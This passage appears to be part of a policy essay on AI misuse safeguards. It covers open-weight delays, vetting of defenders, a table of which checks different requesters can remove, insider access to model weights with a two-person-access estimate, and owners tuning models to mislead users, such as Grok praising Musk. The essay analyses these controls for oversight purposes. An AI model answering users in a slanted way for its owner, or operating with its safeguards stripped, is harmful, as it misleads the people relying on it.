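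Forcing a skilled attacker to use an open model also helps, and it helps more the further such models trail the leading ones. Rescorla finds that the best Chinese models, which include the best open-weight ones, have historically been about six months to a year behind the leaders on an index of general ability compiled by the research group Epoch AI. By some other measures, the newest Chinese models compete with the leaders on certain tasks.

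The value of a year's delay depends on whether defenders use the time. OpenAI says Daybreak is meant to give trusted defenders advanced AI before attackers use it at scale. Its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has released fixes for many of them. These results come from OpenAI, and independent checks remain limited. But if they hold up, someone who gets an equally capable open model next year will not be able to use the fixed flaws against computers with the updates installed.

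Delay helps less against poisons, because there is no equivalent of a software patch for their effects on the body. A year's delay protects the chemist's colleague only for that year, unless hospitals use the time to develop an antidote or suppliers learn to watch for the ingredients.

Strict vetting can also waste defenders' head start. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, relaying a TechCrunch report, mentions security researchers who say the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them behind attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards. If they are right, unvetted attackers are already at work while honest defenders wait for approval.

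Rescorla's recommendation to focus on later effects is compatible with screening. Shah and colleagues include stronger defences in society among their measures, partly because a malicious person may get past the other measures. A supplier who questions an odd order for chemicals will protect the colleague whether the poisoner used Claude, an open model or a library.

### Requesters who control the system

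All of these checks depend on somebody other than the requester running them. Their protection weakens as the requester gains control of the system, and it can vanish altogether:

| Malicious requester | Checks the requester can remove | What may still stop the harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary account holder | None | Screening, account monitoring, vetting, records |
| Holder of open weights | Refusals, screening, monitoring, records and the human start | The remaining physical work, suppliers, the police |
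| Employee of the developer | Some, depending on the employee's access | Colleagues, internal records, the police |
| Head of the developer | Any that the staff agree to remove | Staff who refuse, directors, courts |
| Government | Any it can order a developer to remove, and perhaps the law itself | Independent courts, voters, other states |

When a malicious requester holds open weights, the developer has no account to close and no record to hand over.

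Employees need separate attention because the most dangerous versions of a model usually exist only inside the company. Anthropic's system card mentions a "helpful-only" version that exists during training and has no safeguards, and the company often tests for dangerous abilities using models with the screens switched off. Shah and colleagues recommend limiting the number of people who can access a model's weights on their own. They suggest that staff work through interfaces that allow ordinary development and that the company can protect. For Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes encrypting saved copies of the model, isolating development more strictly and monitoring all of the model's runs inside the company.

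Requiring two people for access makes a large difference in this setting. Suppose that 2,000 staff could each copy the weights alone, and that one in 10,000 such employees were malicious, a hundred times the rate in the general population. The chance that at least one of the 2,000 is malicious would be about 18%. If copying the weights took two people, a thief would need a malicious partner, and the chance that at least two of the staff are malicious would be under 2%. The thief could still deceive or bribe an honest colleague, but that colleague could report it.

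The head of the company may not need to make a request, because he can change how the system answers everybody else. Rescorla describes Chinese models that refuse to answer questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre, and notes that at one point someone had tuned Grok to praise Musk, its owner, effusively. In each case an ordinary person started the run, wanted an honest answer and got a response that served someone else. Checks on requesters do not help here, because the person typing has done nothing wrong.

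Vetting also gives power to the people who run it, because they decide who may use the strongest abilities. The US government already helps choose which life scientists can use Mythos 5.1. It also placed export controls on an earlier version, Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored access for some American organisations only after the government approved. There can be good reasons for such controls, but a government could use the same procedure that keeps a capable AI from poisoners to keep it from critics, while using the AI against them. The ruler described earlier, who consults a private oracle, would be among the first users approved.

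Some protections divide control. A company could require several senior people, including someone from outside, to approve any version of its system without safeguards, and could send a copy of its records to a body that the head of the company doesn't appoint. Staff who build the system may also refuse an improper order, though this protection weakens as AI takes over their work. A government is harder to constrain, since it may control the outside body too.

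Users can sometimes check a provider through confidential computing, in which a machine gives a remote user evidence of which software it is running. Rescorla points out that this evidence can't show whether a secret model answers correctly, and that most commercial versions of the technology fail against someone with physical access to the machine, which the provider usually has.

He therefore thinks it is critical that trusted developers offer both hosted models and models people can run themselves. A citizen who suspects her government has tampered with the main AI service could then ask a model on her own computer the same question and compare the answers. This works only if the developer lets anyone download the model, including the poisoner.
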